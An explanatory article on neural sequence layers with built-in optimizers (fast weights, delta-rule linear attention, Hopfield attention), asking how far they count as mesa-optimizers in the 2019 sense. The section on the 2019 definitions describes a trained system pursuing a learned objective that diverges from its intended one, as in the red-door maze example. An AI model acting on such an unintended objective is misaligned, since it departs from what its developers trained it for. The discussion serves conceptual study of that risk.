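# Sequence layers with a built-in optimizer: fast weights, delta-rule attention, test-time training and the question of mesa-optimization

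## What it means for a layer to contain an optimizer

Some neural networks learn a little each time they read a text. One or more of their layers contain a small model whose weights change with each word, and each change is a step that lowers a loss defined in the layer's own equations. Engineers build such layers mainly to give a network a memory for long texts that needs little computation. The layers also relate to a worry in AI safety, named mesa-optimization in 2019, that training might produce a network which is itself an optimizer, with an objective nobody chose. How closely they relate to it depends on the meaning of "optimizer", a word that the engineers and AI safety researchers have used rather differently.

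### Language models and their memory

A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from a Stanford University (2025) lecture, the model receives "So long and thanks for all" and returns a probability for each word in its vocabulary; the program then chooses one, here "the". Training a network means choosing its parameters to minimize a cost function (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). For a language model, the cost is the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. Gradient descent minimizes this loss by computing how it would change with each parameter, moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeating.

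Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, which TU Berlin's *Language Modeling* defines as the exponential of that average loss. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens would have a perplexity of 10. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a perplexity of 11.09 for a small model with 125 million parameters. This means an average loss of about 2.4, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among eleven tokens.

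The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). It is a stack of layers in which self-attention alternates with small feedforward networks (Irie and Gershman, 2025, *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*). The feedforward networks process each position in the text separately. Only the attention layers let the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens, and any layer that does this is called a sequence layer. Sun and colleagues describe every sequence layer by its initial state, a rule for updating the state at each token, and a rule for computing an output from the state.

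In self-attention the layer first turns the vector x for the current token into three others, by means of three learned matrices:

k = θ_K x,  v = θ_V x,  q = θ_Q x.

The key k is an address to write to, the value v is the content to write there, and the query q is an address to read from. The state is simply the list of all keys and values so far. To produce its output at token t, the layer takes the dot product of the query with every stored key, which gives one similarity score per earlier token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, so that they become positive weights α adding up to one, with the largest scores standing out. The output is the weighted average of the stored values:

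y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ.

The layer never compresses the list, and a query can pick out one token among thousands. But the list grows with the text, and the layer scans all of it at every step, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. Practical systems fix a maximum length in advance and drop whatever falls outside it.

A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size, whereas attention keeps a list that grows with every token. In older recurrent networks the state was a vector. In the layers discussed here it is a matrix W or the weights of a small network. The layer reads a matrix state by multiplying it by the query q, which gives Wq. A 64-by-64 matrix holds 4,096 numbers whether the layer has read ten tokens or ten million, so the computation per token stays constant, but the layer has to compress what it reads. Irie and Gershman show that without the softmax,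 attention's growing list can do nothing that a matrix of fixed size cannot.

The entries of W are called fast weights because they change as the network processes its input. The matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q, like all the network's ordinary parameters, are slow weights, which are learned in training and stay fixed afterwards.

### A gradient step inside the layer

A memory of fixed size needs a rule for what to keep. One option is to treat each incoming key k and value v as a training example. The memory W should return v when given k, so a natural loss for this token is the squared error, ½‖v − Wk‖².

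Suppose that k, v and W are single numbers, with k = 2, v = 6 and W = 0. The memory returns 0 instead of 6, and the loss is 18. The derivative of the loss with respect to W is −k(v − Wk) = −12, so the loss falls as W rises. A step of size 0.1 against the derivative moves W to 1.2. The memory now returns 2.4, and the loss drops to 6.48. The layer has reduced the error, though not to zero, using only a little multiplication and addition.

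Sun and colleagues write the general case, for any small model with weights W and any loss ℓ that the layer can compute from the current token, as

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the collection of derivatives with respect to all the entries of W, and η is the step size. The loss ℓ is the layer's inner objective. No human labels enter into it, because the token itself supplies both the input and the target. Different choices of ℓ and of the small model give different layers, some of them decades old.

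There are two learning processes, one inside the other. The inner loop updates W token by token within a single text and resets it to the same initial value for each new text. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts θ_K, θ_V, θ_Q and the other slow weights across many texts to lower the next-token loss. The slow weights act as fixed settings of the inner loss function, while the outer loop treats W as an intermediate result of computing the prediction rather than as a parameter. Because the inner step already contains a gradient, the outer loop has to take gradients of gradients, which is common in meta-learning (training a system to learn). The outer loop stops when training ends, but the inner loop still runs on every text the network processes.

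Programmers specify the form of the inner objective, "return v when given k", but the outer loop determines what the keys and values are. Sun and colleagues describe this as selecting one task from a family of possible tasks. The outer loop selects it using only next-token loss, which has no term for how well the memory does at its inner task, so a low inner loss matters in training only to the extent that it helps the network predict text.

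### The 2019 definitions

The safety vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function the system represents explicitly. A route planner qualifies, and so does gradient descent in ordinary training, where the candidates are parameter settings and the objective function is the loss.

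Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not the result it brings about. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. A person did the searching earlier, when looking for a shape that would hold water. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the finished classifier usually just computes its answer without searching.

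The cap comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which credits Abram Demski with much of the example. Filan was criticizing definitions under which a system optimizes for a quantity if that quantity is higher than it would be without the system, or with the system's parts in random order. A bottle cap meets such definitions, so they are too broad. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that they are also too narrow, because some real optimizers don't meet them. A chess program with an identical standby ready to take over would not meet them, because removing the first program would not change who wins, even though that program does search for moves.

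If training finds a network that is an optimizer in this sense, there are two optimizers to keep track of. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. The network is a mesa-optimizer (they take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion by which it selects its own outputs is the mesa-objective. They write the relation as

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)],  where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

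Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π_θ for its policy (its behaviour), and E for the expected value. The base optimizer picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-optimizer, idealized as perfect, picks the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective. The base objective depends only on the network's behaviour, so two networks that behave the same in training get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ.

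In their toy case, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that learned the first objective still goes to the door, while one that learned the second goes just as competently to a red object. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to agree with the base objective, and outer alignment is the separate problem of getting the base objective to agree with what the programmers want.

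Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network, considered as an algorithm that carries out some optimization, not a subsystem or subagent that has emerged inside it. This is easy to forget when discussing layers. They also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this, together with how little anyone could see inside a neural network at the time, made it hard to tell whether a given model was one.

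### Two optimizers by design

The 2019 paper was mostly about optimization that might arise in training without anyone designing it. But to illustrate an optimizer inside a network, it cited two systems whose designers had built one in.

*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that choose actions by estimating the total reward likely to follow each one. A conventional network for this task encodes the current game screen, then computes the estimates from the encoding with a few ordinary layers. TreeQN replaces those layers with a look-ahead tree. A learned transition function predicts the encoded state that each action would lead to, then the states after those, down to a set depth. Other learned functions predict the reward for each step and the value of each state, and the network passes these predictions back up the tree, giving most weight to the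 best branches. The whole tree is trained as part of the network, so the learned model of the game adapts to its use in the search.

In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) used gradient descent instead of a tree to plan. Their network encodes an image of the current situation and an image of the goal. It starts with a random sequence of actions, predicts the encoded state they would lead to, and measures the distance from that state to the encoded goal. It then takes a gradient step on the actions to reduce this distance, and repeats the process a fixed number of times. An outer loss compares the finished plan with an expert's demonstration and trains the encoder and the predictive model by backpropagating through all the planning steps. Srinivas and colleagues speak of "nested objectives". The structure matches the two loops above, except that the inner loop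 adjusts a plan, whereas in a sequence layer it adjusts a memory.

In both systems the optimization is explicit in the design, but the evidence on how much the trained networks rely on it is uneven. Universal Planning Networks did better with more planning steps at test time, as one would expect if they relied on the inner descent. For TreeQN, deeper trees often beat shallower ones, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the system can equally be regarded as a tree-shaped recursive network with no model of the game. Nothing forces the predicted states to match the states that follow in the game. Adding a loss to make them match did not improve performance, and Farquhar and colleagues left reliably interpretable plans as an open problem.

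### Three claims to keep apart

The sentence "this layer contains an optimizer" can make three claims of very different strength.

In the weakest sense, a layer contains an optimizer if its update has the form of a step that lowers some function. This can be checked from the equations alone, and it is true of a great many layers. Irie and Gershman list ten update rules from the literature and give a local loss for each. Even the simplest rule, which adds vkᵀ to W regardless of what W already returns for k, is a gradient step on −vᵀWk. This is an odd loss to minimize, because making W larger can lower it without limit, but the algebra is correct. For test-time-training layers, which update W by explicit gradient steps on a squared error, Sun and colleagues also measured the inner loss in a trained network and found that a single step lowers it.

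A stronger claim is that the layer helps the trained network because the step lowers the inner objective. This does not follow from the form of the update. The outer loop trains the keys, values and queries to improve next-token prediction, and it could in principle find settings where the same arithmetic serves some other purpose. Testing the claim therefore requires experiments on trained networks. If it is true, lowering the inner objective further should improve the predictions, within limits, and reversing the direction of the step should make them worse.

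The strongest claim is that the network as a whole has a goal, meaning that it selects its actions by how well they score on an objective of its own, and keeps doing so in situations unlike those of training. This is the claim behind the safety worry. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their concern is ultimately optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system which searches will have coherent objectives, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. A network might fit values to keys at every token in every layer and have no goal of this kind. It is also possible that a network with no loss in any layer's equations has one.

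## Fast weights and the delta rule, 1987 to 2021

The two simplest rules for writing to a matrix memory are older than the layers that use them. The first, which adds vkᵀ to the matrix, descends from the learning rule that Donald Hebb described in 1949. In 1960 Widrow and Hoff published the second, the delta rule, which adds only a correction. Between 1987 and 2021 researchers built both rules into networks whose weights change while they read a sequence. They also found that attention without the softmax is a matrix memory that uses the first rule.

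### Weights with two speeds

Neural networks of the 1980s usually had one weight per connection and kept temporary information in the activity of their units. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection two weights, a slow one that holds long-term knowledge and a fast one. The fast weight changes more readily and decays towards zero, so its size reflects only the recent past. The connection's effective weight is the sum of the two.

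Hinton and Plaut listed several uses for such a temporary overlay, including storing a new association after a single presentation and holding the state of a procedure while it calls a subprocedure. They then tested a new use, the recovery of old memories. A small network learned to associate 100 random pairs of 10-bit vectors. They then trained it on five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged what it had learned. When they retrained it on half of the original pairs, its performance on the other half improved almost as much as on the retrained half early in the retraining. The same happened when they retrained it on only 10 of the 100 pairs.

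The recovery occurs because many weights together store each association, so retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. The pairs were random, so a shared pattern can't explain it. For a simpler network without hidden units, Hinton and Plaut calculated that a pair left out of the retraining should at first improve 94% as much as a retrained one. They noted that slow weights alone would produce the same effect. Fast weights make the recovery temporary, and the newer associations return once the fast weights have decayed.

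Backpropagation updated the fast and slow weights using the same error derivatives, and the two sets differed only in step size and decay. Training the fast weights therefore still required the correct output for each item.

### A slow network that programs a fast one

In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) used one feedforward network to change the weights of another. Both networks receive the input at each time step. The slow network outputs changes to the fast network's weights, and the fast network outputs the system's answer. The slow network is trained by gradient descent on the errors in these answers, with derivatives that run back through the whole history of changes to the fast weights. The system needs the correct answers only for this training. The fast weights serve as its short-term memory.

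In the most direct design, the slow network has one output for every fast weight, which becomes too many as the fast network grows. Schmidhuber's alternative has one output for each unit where a fast connection starts and one for each unit where it ends, and changes each fast weight by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. For a fast layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the slow network then produces 128 numbers per step instead of 4,096. The outputs for the starting units form the vector now called the key, k, and those for the end units form the value, v. In matrix notation, the weight change is the outer product vkᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ.

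The two experiments were tiny. In the first, the system saw a stream of events A, B and C and had to switch its output on whenever B occurred for the first time since the latest A, however long the gap. It learned this within 300 time steps with one output per fast weight, and within 800 with the product form. In the second, it had to remember which of three slots a driver had parked in while irrelevant inputs kept changing, and it learned this within 6,000 steps. Until then, such tasks had seemed to require recurrent networks, which hold information in the activity of their units. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, a 1992 journal article on the two-network system, stressed that fast weights might save storage, since a single weight may hold what would otherwise take a whole unit.

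Schmidhuber's system had no inner objective. He chose the outer product as a compact format for instructions, and the system's only loss was the error in its answers.

### From fast weights to linear attention

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, added a fast matrix to an ordinary recurrent network. With H units, such a network can hold about H numbers describing the current sequence in its vector of activities h, whereas a matrix of fast weights between the units has room for H². At every step their network writes h into the matrix as both key and value:

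W ← γW + ηhhᵀ,

with a decay factor γ of 0.95 and a step size η of 0.5. To compute its next state, the network multiplies a provisional state by W, adds the result to its other inputs, and repeats this a few times.

Reading this memory is a form of attention. If W starts at zero, multiplying it by a vector q gives η times the sum of all past vectors h, each weighted by its dot product with q and by a discount for its age. Ba and colleagues could therefore store a list of past vectors instead of the matrix, which was more efficient for short sequences.

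Ba and colleagues tested the network on strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the correct answer is 9, the digit that followed the first c. With 20 units, it was wrong on 1.81% of the test strings, against 60.81% for an LSTM, the standard gated recurrent network. With 50 units, the LSTM's error rate fell to 1.85%, and with 100 neither network made errors, so the extra memory mattered mainly when the activity vector was too small for the task. They knew that error-correcting rules can use the weights much more efficiently, but preferred the outer product because it stores a vector in one step.

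Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced attention's growing list of keys and values with a matrix. The idea is easiest to see if one simply removes the softmax from attention. Each stored value then counts in proportion to the dot product of its key with the query, and the terms can be regrouped:

y = v₁(k₁ᵀq) + … + vₜ(kₜᵀq) = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ)q = Wq.

The matrix in brackets grows by one outer product per token and keeps its size, which makes the layer a recurrent network.

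Katharopoulos and colleagues also wanted the attention weights to stay positive and add up to one, as they do with the softmax. They therefore pass every key and query through a feature map φ that makes all entries positive, then divide the output by the total weight, which the layer computes from a running sum of the mapped keys. This does not reproduce softmax attention exactly, because that would require a feature map with infinitely many components.

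During training, the layer can still process all the tokens of a text in parallel. On images of handwritten digits, generated pixel by pixel, the linear transformer reached 0.644 bits per dimension (lower is better) against 0.621 for softmax attention, and generated 142.8 images per second against 0.45. This 317-fold speedup somewhat overstates the advantage of linear attention, because faster implementations of softmax attention store keys and values between steps and the baseline did not. In speech recognition, linear attention lost more accuracy, with a phoneme error rate of 8.08% against 5.12% for softmax attention.

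Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that this recurrence is the same as the 1991 outer-product system, apart from the normalization. The slow matrices θ_K and θ_V serve as the slow network, turning each token into the key and value that change W. Ba and colleagues had already shown the equivalence for unnormalized attention, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes. Schlag and colleagues used the equivalence to examine how much such a memory can store and whether it can revise what it has stored.

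### The capacity limit

Suppose that an additive memory has stored n pairs, with keys of length one. Reading it with one of the stored keys, kⱼ, gives

Wkⱼ = vⱼ + the sum of vᵢ(kᵢᵀkⱼ) over all the other pairs.

The sum is interference from the other pairs. For arbitrary values, it is zero only if every other key is orthogonal to kⱼ, meaning their dot product is zero. At most d vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so an additive memory with d-dimensional keys can store at most d arbitrary associations without error. With more, some keys must overlap, and querying with one of those keys returns a mixture of values.

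A better write rule can relax the condition on the keys but cannot raise the limit. For any d linearly independent keys, some matrix returns the right value for each. With more than d keys, at least one is a linear combination of the others, so a linear memory's output for that key is determined by its outputs for the others. Ba and colleagues gave the same bound for their network, whose N² weights can store at most N vectors with N real-valued components.

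To test the limit, Schlag and colleagues trained models to read a list of random key-value pairs and then return the value for one of the keys. The keys had 64 dimensions, and the number of pairs ran from 20 to 600. Linear attention began making errors at about 60 pairs. Feature maps that expand the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions delayed the errors until the number of pairs was close to the number of dimensions. Softmax attention, which keeps every pair, did best, although its training did not fully converge above 500 pairs.

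A long text quickly exceeds such limits. In the smaller of the language models that Schlag and colleagues trained, each memory matrix used 16-dimensional keys to store associations from 256 tokens. An overfull memory should discard some associations to make room for others, but the additive rule cannot remove any. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) presents the delta rule as an answer to this capacity problem. The rule lets the layer replace stored associations, though the number of dimensions stays the same.

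### Both rules as gradient steps

Schlag and colleagues arrived at their rule by thinking of memory as something to edit. For each new pair, the layer first reads the value that W currently returns for k. It mixes this old value with the new value v in the proportions 1 − β and β, writes the mixture at k, and removes the old value. The result simplifies to

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

This is the delta rule. The layer computes the step size β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token using a separate set of slow weights, so training determines how strongly each token overwrites the memory.

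The additive write and the delta rule are also gradient steps on two different inner objectives, as von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, show. For the additive write, the objective is

ℓ(W) = −vᵀWk.

Written out, this is minus the sum of vᵢWᵢⱼkⱼ over all i and j. The derivative with respect to the entry Wᵢⱼ is −vᵢkⱼ, so the gradient is the matrix −vkᵀ. A step of size one against the gradient gives

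W ← W + vkᵀ.

This objective rewards a large dot product between the memory's output Wk and the value v, so the output should point in the direction of v and be as long as possible. The gradient does not depend on W, so the update for a key-value pair is the same whether the memory already returns the correct value or has never stored the pair.

Because larger weights can lower this objective without limit, it has no minimum unless one adds a regularizer, meaning a penalty on large weights. Adding (μ/2)‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, puts the minimum at W = vkᵀ/μ. The gradient becomes −vkᵀ + μW, and a step of size η gives

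W ← (1 − ημ)W + ηvkᵀ.

This is an additive memory with decay. The decay that Ba and colleagues used corresponds to μ = 0.1. Von Oswald and colleagues derive gated linear attention the same way, with a decay that depends on the token.

For the delta rule, the objective is half the squared error,

ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖².

The objective's derivative with respect to Wᵢⱼ is the i-th component of the error Wk − v, multiplied by kⱼ. The gradient is therefore (Wk − v)kᵀ, and a step of size β against it is exactly the delta rule. The objective reaches its minimum of zero for every W with Wk = v, so minimizing it requires the memory's output to match v in length as well as direction. Once the memory returns v, the gradient is zero and the write changes nothing.

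A delta step multiplies the error for the current key by 1 − β‖k‖². If k has length one and β = 1, one step removes the error completely, and the new W is the matrix closest to the old W among those that return v for k. The error grows whenever β‖k‖² exceeds 2, which can happen with long keys. Schlag and colleagues rescale each mapped key so that its components add up to one, to balance what the layer writes against what it removes. Their language models diverged without this. Since the components are never negative, the rescaling also keeps every key's length at or below one, so no step overshoots.

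When the memory is empty (W = 0), the squared-error and additive-write objectives have the same gradient, −vkᵀ. An additive memory therefore results from computing the squared-error gradient for every token at W = 0 and summing the steps, regardless of what W already contains. This is how gradient descent on a linear model can be equivalent to linear attention, a result that Sun and colleagues reported in 2023.

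Ordinary gradient descent on a linear layer also adds outer products of error signals and inputs to the weights, so the trained layer's output is its initial output plus unnormalized attention over the training examples. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* uses this to show which training examples contribute to a prediction.

### Two overlapping keys

A small example shows how the two rules differ. The values are single numbers, so W is a row of two numbers, and it starts at (0, 0). Each rule writes the value 1 at the key a = (1, 0), then the value 0 at the key b = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap.

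Both rules give W = (1, 0) after the write at a. At b, the additive rule adds zero times the key, so W stays at (1, 0) and reading it at b returns 0.6 instead of 0. This outcome is unavoidable under the additive rule's objective, which is zero for every W when v = 0.

With β = 1, the delta rule first reads W at b and gets 0.6, so the error v − Wk is −0.6. It then adds −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48) to W, which makes W = (0.64, −0.48). Reading at b now returns 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, the correct value. Reading at a returns 0.64, although the correct value is still 1. The step lowered the loss only on the current pair, and it changed the reading at a because the keys overlap.

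| Memory | W | Read at a (correct: 1) | Read at b (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Delta rule, each pair once | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Delta rule, each pair twice | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.87 | 0 |

Writing both pairs again in the same order reduces the error, and the output at a approaches 1 with further rounds. Von Oswald and colleagues observe more generally that a delta-rule memory needs several presentations to reduce its errors, whereas an exact least-squares fit gets both of these pairs right at once. A layer that processes a text once does not normally get these repetitions.

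The delta rule does best when overwriting a stored value. Suppose W = (1, 5), so the memory holds 1 at the key (1, 0) and 5 at the orthogonal key (0, 1). If the value at (1, 0) changes to 3, the additive rule gives W = (4, 5), which returns 4 at that key, the sum of the old and new values. The delta rule with β = 1 computes an error of 2 and gives W = (3, 5), which returns the new value at (1, 0) and still returns 5 at (0, 1). With β = 0.5, the update would go only halfway, to (2, 5).

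Decay can also remove an old value, but it cannot target a specific one. A gated rule that Peng and colleagues proposed at about the same time multiplies the whole of W by 1 − β before adding β times the new outer product. With β = 0.5, it also moves the first number to 2, but it reduces the unrelated 5 to 2.5. Schlag and colleagues prove that this difference holds in general for orthogonal keys. The delta rule protects other values less as their keys overlap more with the key being updated, as a and b show.

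### The delta rule in trained networks

Schlag and colleagues tested overwriting in trained models with sequences of 40 key-value pairs, drawn at random from 20 keys and 20 values so that many keys received new values. The model had to return the latest value for a given key. The additive rule failed, even though the memory had room for all 20 keys, and the delta rule outperformed every alternative they tried.

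They then trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, and called the linear transformer with the delta rule a Delta Network. Its test perplexity was lower than that of the additive version at both sizes, though still above that of softmax attention:

| Model | Softmax attention | Linear attention, additive | Linear attention, delta rule |
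|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million parameters, context of 256 words | 34.1 | 38.3 | 35.5 |
| 90 million parameters, context of 384 words | 29.6 | 33.0 | 31.5 |

The delta rule's improvement probably comes largely from its ability to replace outdated values. Limited capacity seems unlikely to explain it, even though these models had far more words in context than key dimensions. When Schlag and colleagues expanded the keys of the smaller model from 16 to 256 dimensions, as many as there were words in the context, the additive version did no better than before, with a perplexity of 38.8, while the delta rule reached 35.0. They suggest that language modelling may not require exact retrieval, and so may be less affected by the capacity limit than the artificial tasks are.

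The contrast was greatest when Schlag and colleagues carried the memory W over from one segment of text to the next instead of resetting it. The additive model's perplexity rose above 260, while the Delta Network reached 29.4, slightly better than its best result with a limited context. Transformer-XL, which stores activations from earlier segments, scored 65.5 with a memory of the same size and 30.1 with about eight times as much. With 48 times as much, it scored 25.5, clearly better than the Delta Network. The comparison did not include an additive memory with decay, which would also have kept W from growing indefinitely.

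These results show that the delta rule is a better component than plain addition. They are consistent with the explanation that the rule helps because each write lowers the squared error. They do not isolate that cause, because each network learned keys, values and queries to suit its own rule, and Schlag and colleagues did not vary the inner step in a trained network.

The delta rule added little computation. With custom code, the smaller model processed 63,000 words per second with it and 66,000 without it. Scaling up was harder because each correction depends on what W contains after all the earlier ones. A fast method for training such layers on many tokens in parallel came only in 2024.

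## Hopfield networks and attention as energy minimization

In a fast-weight layer, the memory changes with every token, and the query is only used to retrieve from it. In the associative memory that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, the stored patterns stay fixed, and the query changes step by step until it settles at or near one of them. Each step lowers a function called the energy. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that one version of this step has the same formula as softmax attention. This suggests that a transformer minimizes an energy as it processes its input, but an ordinary transformer layer also does several things that the energy does not account for.

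### Hopfield's memory

Hopfield's network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and the vector σ of these values is its state. Each stored pattern ξ is also a vector of N such values. As Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, write the model, its weights and energy for K patterns are

T = ξ₁ξ₁ᵀ + … + ξ_Kξ_Kᵀ,  E(σ) = −½σᵀTσ.

T is an additive memory in which every pattern serves as both key and value. The energy equals minus half the sum of the squared dot products (ξᵀσ)², so it is low when the state closely resembles a stored pattern or its negation.

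The network updates one unit at a time. The only part of the energy that depends on unit i is −σᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the sum of Tᵢⱼσⱼ over all the other units. Each update gives σᵢ the same sign as hᵢ, which makes this part as low as possible, so no update can raise the energy. Since there are finitely many states, the network eventually stops changing. For example, a network that stores the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and starts at (1, 1, −1, 1) has an initial energy of −2. For the last unit, h is −3, so the unit flips to −1. The state now matches the pattern, and the energy is −8. In 1984 Hopfield obtained similar behaviour from units with continuous values.

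If the patterns are random, the network can reliably store about 0.14N of them. Beyond that, neighbouring memories merge into low-energy states that match none of the patterns. Krotov and Hopfield explain that the energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a pattern, so that several other patterns contribute about as much to it as the right one. They replaced the square with a higher power:

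E(σ) = −(ξ₁ᵀσ)ⁿ − … − (ξ_Kᵀσ)ⁿ.

With 100 units, a perfect match has a dot product of 100 and outweighs a partial match of 20 by a factor of 25 when n = 2 and 125 when n = 3. The capacity of this "dense" memory grows as Nⁿ⁻¹. For recall without errors, Krotov and Hopfield's large-N formula gives about 11 patterns for 100 units with n = 2, and about 360 with n = 3.

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, replaced the power with an exponential and proved that the capacity then grows exponentially with N. Ramsauer and colleagues add that at the limit of 2^(N/2) patterns, each pattern is still a resting point, but the region of states that lead to it shrinks to nothing. These capacities are consistent with the limit of d associations for a linear memory with d-dimensional keys, because an exponential memory keeps the whole list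 of patterns, as attention does. An N-by-N matrix is no longer enough to compute its energy.

### The continuous energy

Ramsauer and colleagues carried the exponential version over to patterns and states with continuous values, which a network needs if gradient descent is to train it. With the stored patterns written as keys k₁ to k_N and the state as a query q, their energy is

E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/β) log(exp(βk₁ᵀq) + … + exp(βk_Nᵀq)) + constant.

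The logarithm is a smooth version of the largest dot product between q and any key, and the positive number β controls how much the largest one dominates. The term ½‖q‖² keeps the state from growing without limit. The update is

q ← α₁k₁ + … + α_Nk_N,

where the weights α are the softmax of βk₁ᵀq, …, βk_Nᵀq. The new state is thus an average of the stored patterns, weighted by how well each matched the old state.

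To see why this lowers the energy, call the new state g. It is also the gradient of the smooth maximum at the old state q₀. The smooth maximum is convex and enters the energy with a minus sign, so its contribution is concave, and a concave function never rises above its tangent. Replacing it with its tangent at q₀ gives a simpler function,

S(q) = ½‖q‖² − gᵀq + constant,

which equals E at q₀ and is nowhere below E. The minimum of S is at q = g. Moving there lowers S by ½‖g − q₀‖², so it lowers E by at least as much. Ramsauer and colleagues base their convergence proof on this method, the concave-convex procedure. The gradient of E is q − g, so the update is also a gradient step of size one.

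The energy therefore always converges under repeated updates. The state approaches points where the gradient is zero, which can be saddle points or minima. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* distinguishes three kinds of minima: one near a single pattern, one near the average of a group of similar patterns (a metastable state), and one near the average of all patterns. The softmax gives every pattern some weight, so the state does not settle exactly on a stored pattern. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) removes this drawback by using sparse weights.

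### Two stored patterns

Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state starts at (0.6, 0.4). With β = 8, the two scores are 4.8 and 3.2, and softmax converts them to weights of about 0.83 and 0.17. These weights are also the coordinates of the new state. The table omits the energy's constant term, so energies are comparable only within a column.

| Updates | State, β = 8 | Energy, β = 8 | State, β = 1 | Energy, β = 1 |
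|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.400) | −0.363 | (0.600, 0.400) | −0.938 |
| 1 | (0.832, 0.168) | −0.472 | (0.550, 0.450) | −0.942 |
| 2 | (0.995, 0.005) | −0.500 | (0.525, 0.475) | −0.943 |
| Limit | (0.9997, 0.0003) | −0.500 | (0.500, 0.500) | −0.943 |

With β = 8, the state moves almost all the way to the nearer pattern in two updates. With β = 1, it drifts to the average of the two patterns and loses the information about which was nearer. The energy falls in both cases, so lowering the energy doesn't guarantee retrieving a memory. For these patterns, the behavior changes at β = 2. Below this, the average is the only resting point, and above it, the state moves away from the average unless it starts exactly halfway between the patterns.

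Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough to retrieve a pattern that is well separated from the others if the state starts close to it. Separation, Δ, is the pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. The error after one update shrinks exponentially as β(Δ − 2rM) grows, where M is the length of the longest pattern and r is the distance from the pattern to the starting state or the resting point, whichever is farther. In the example, Δ = 1, M = 1 and r is about 0.57, so the term in parentheses is negative and the theorem gives no useful bound. The state does need a second update to get close to (1, 0).

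Their capacity theorem also applies only to random patterns of equal length. It counts a pattern as stored if every state in a sphere around it converges to a single resting point inside that sphere, and the spheres don't overlap. The guaranteed number of patterns is √p · c^((d−1)/4), where d is the dimension, p is the accepted probability of failure, and c depends on β, d, p and the patterns' length. For one of their settings (d = 20, β = 1, p = 0.001 and patterns about 13 units long), c is 3.15, which guarantees only about seven patterns. But the guaranteed number grows exponentially with dimension, and in 100 dimensions, with the lengths scaled up in proportion to √(d − 1), it is more than 40 billion.

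### Optimizing the query instead of the memory

A delta-rule step changes W and so affects every later read, whereas a Hopfield step changes only q. A Hopfield layer keeps only the output of each query's optimization, and the next query starts from its own initial state. New tokens add patterns to the list, which changes the energy for later queries, but the list's contents are not chosen by optimization.

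The two views share some algebra, which can obscure this difference. Von Oswald and colleagues call −vᵀWk, the loss behind the additive write, the "Hopfield" loss because it has the same form as the energy of Hopfield's continuous network. But during recall in Hopfield's network, the state changes to lower the energy while the weights stay fixed.

### Does a transformer layer minimize this energy?

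To obtain transformer attention, Ramsauer and colleagues set β to one over the square root of the key dimension, compute the stored patterns and the state with the learned key and query matrices, and multiply the result by a value matrix. The weights α then equal the attention weights, but multiplying by the value matrix moves the result away from the state that lowered the energy. In the example with β = 8, a value matrix that reverses all signs would turn (0.832, 0.168) into (−0.832, −0.168), where the energy is 0.528, higher than at the start.

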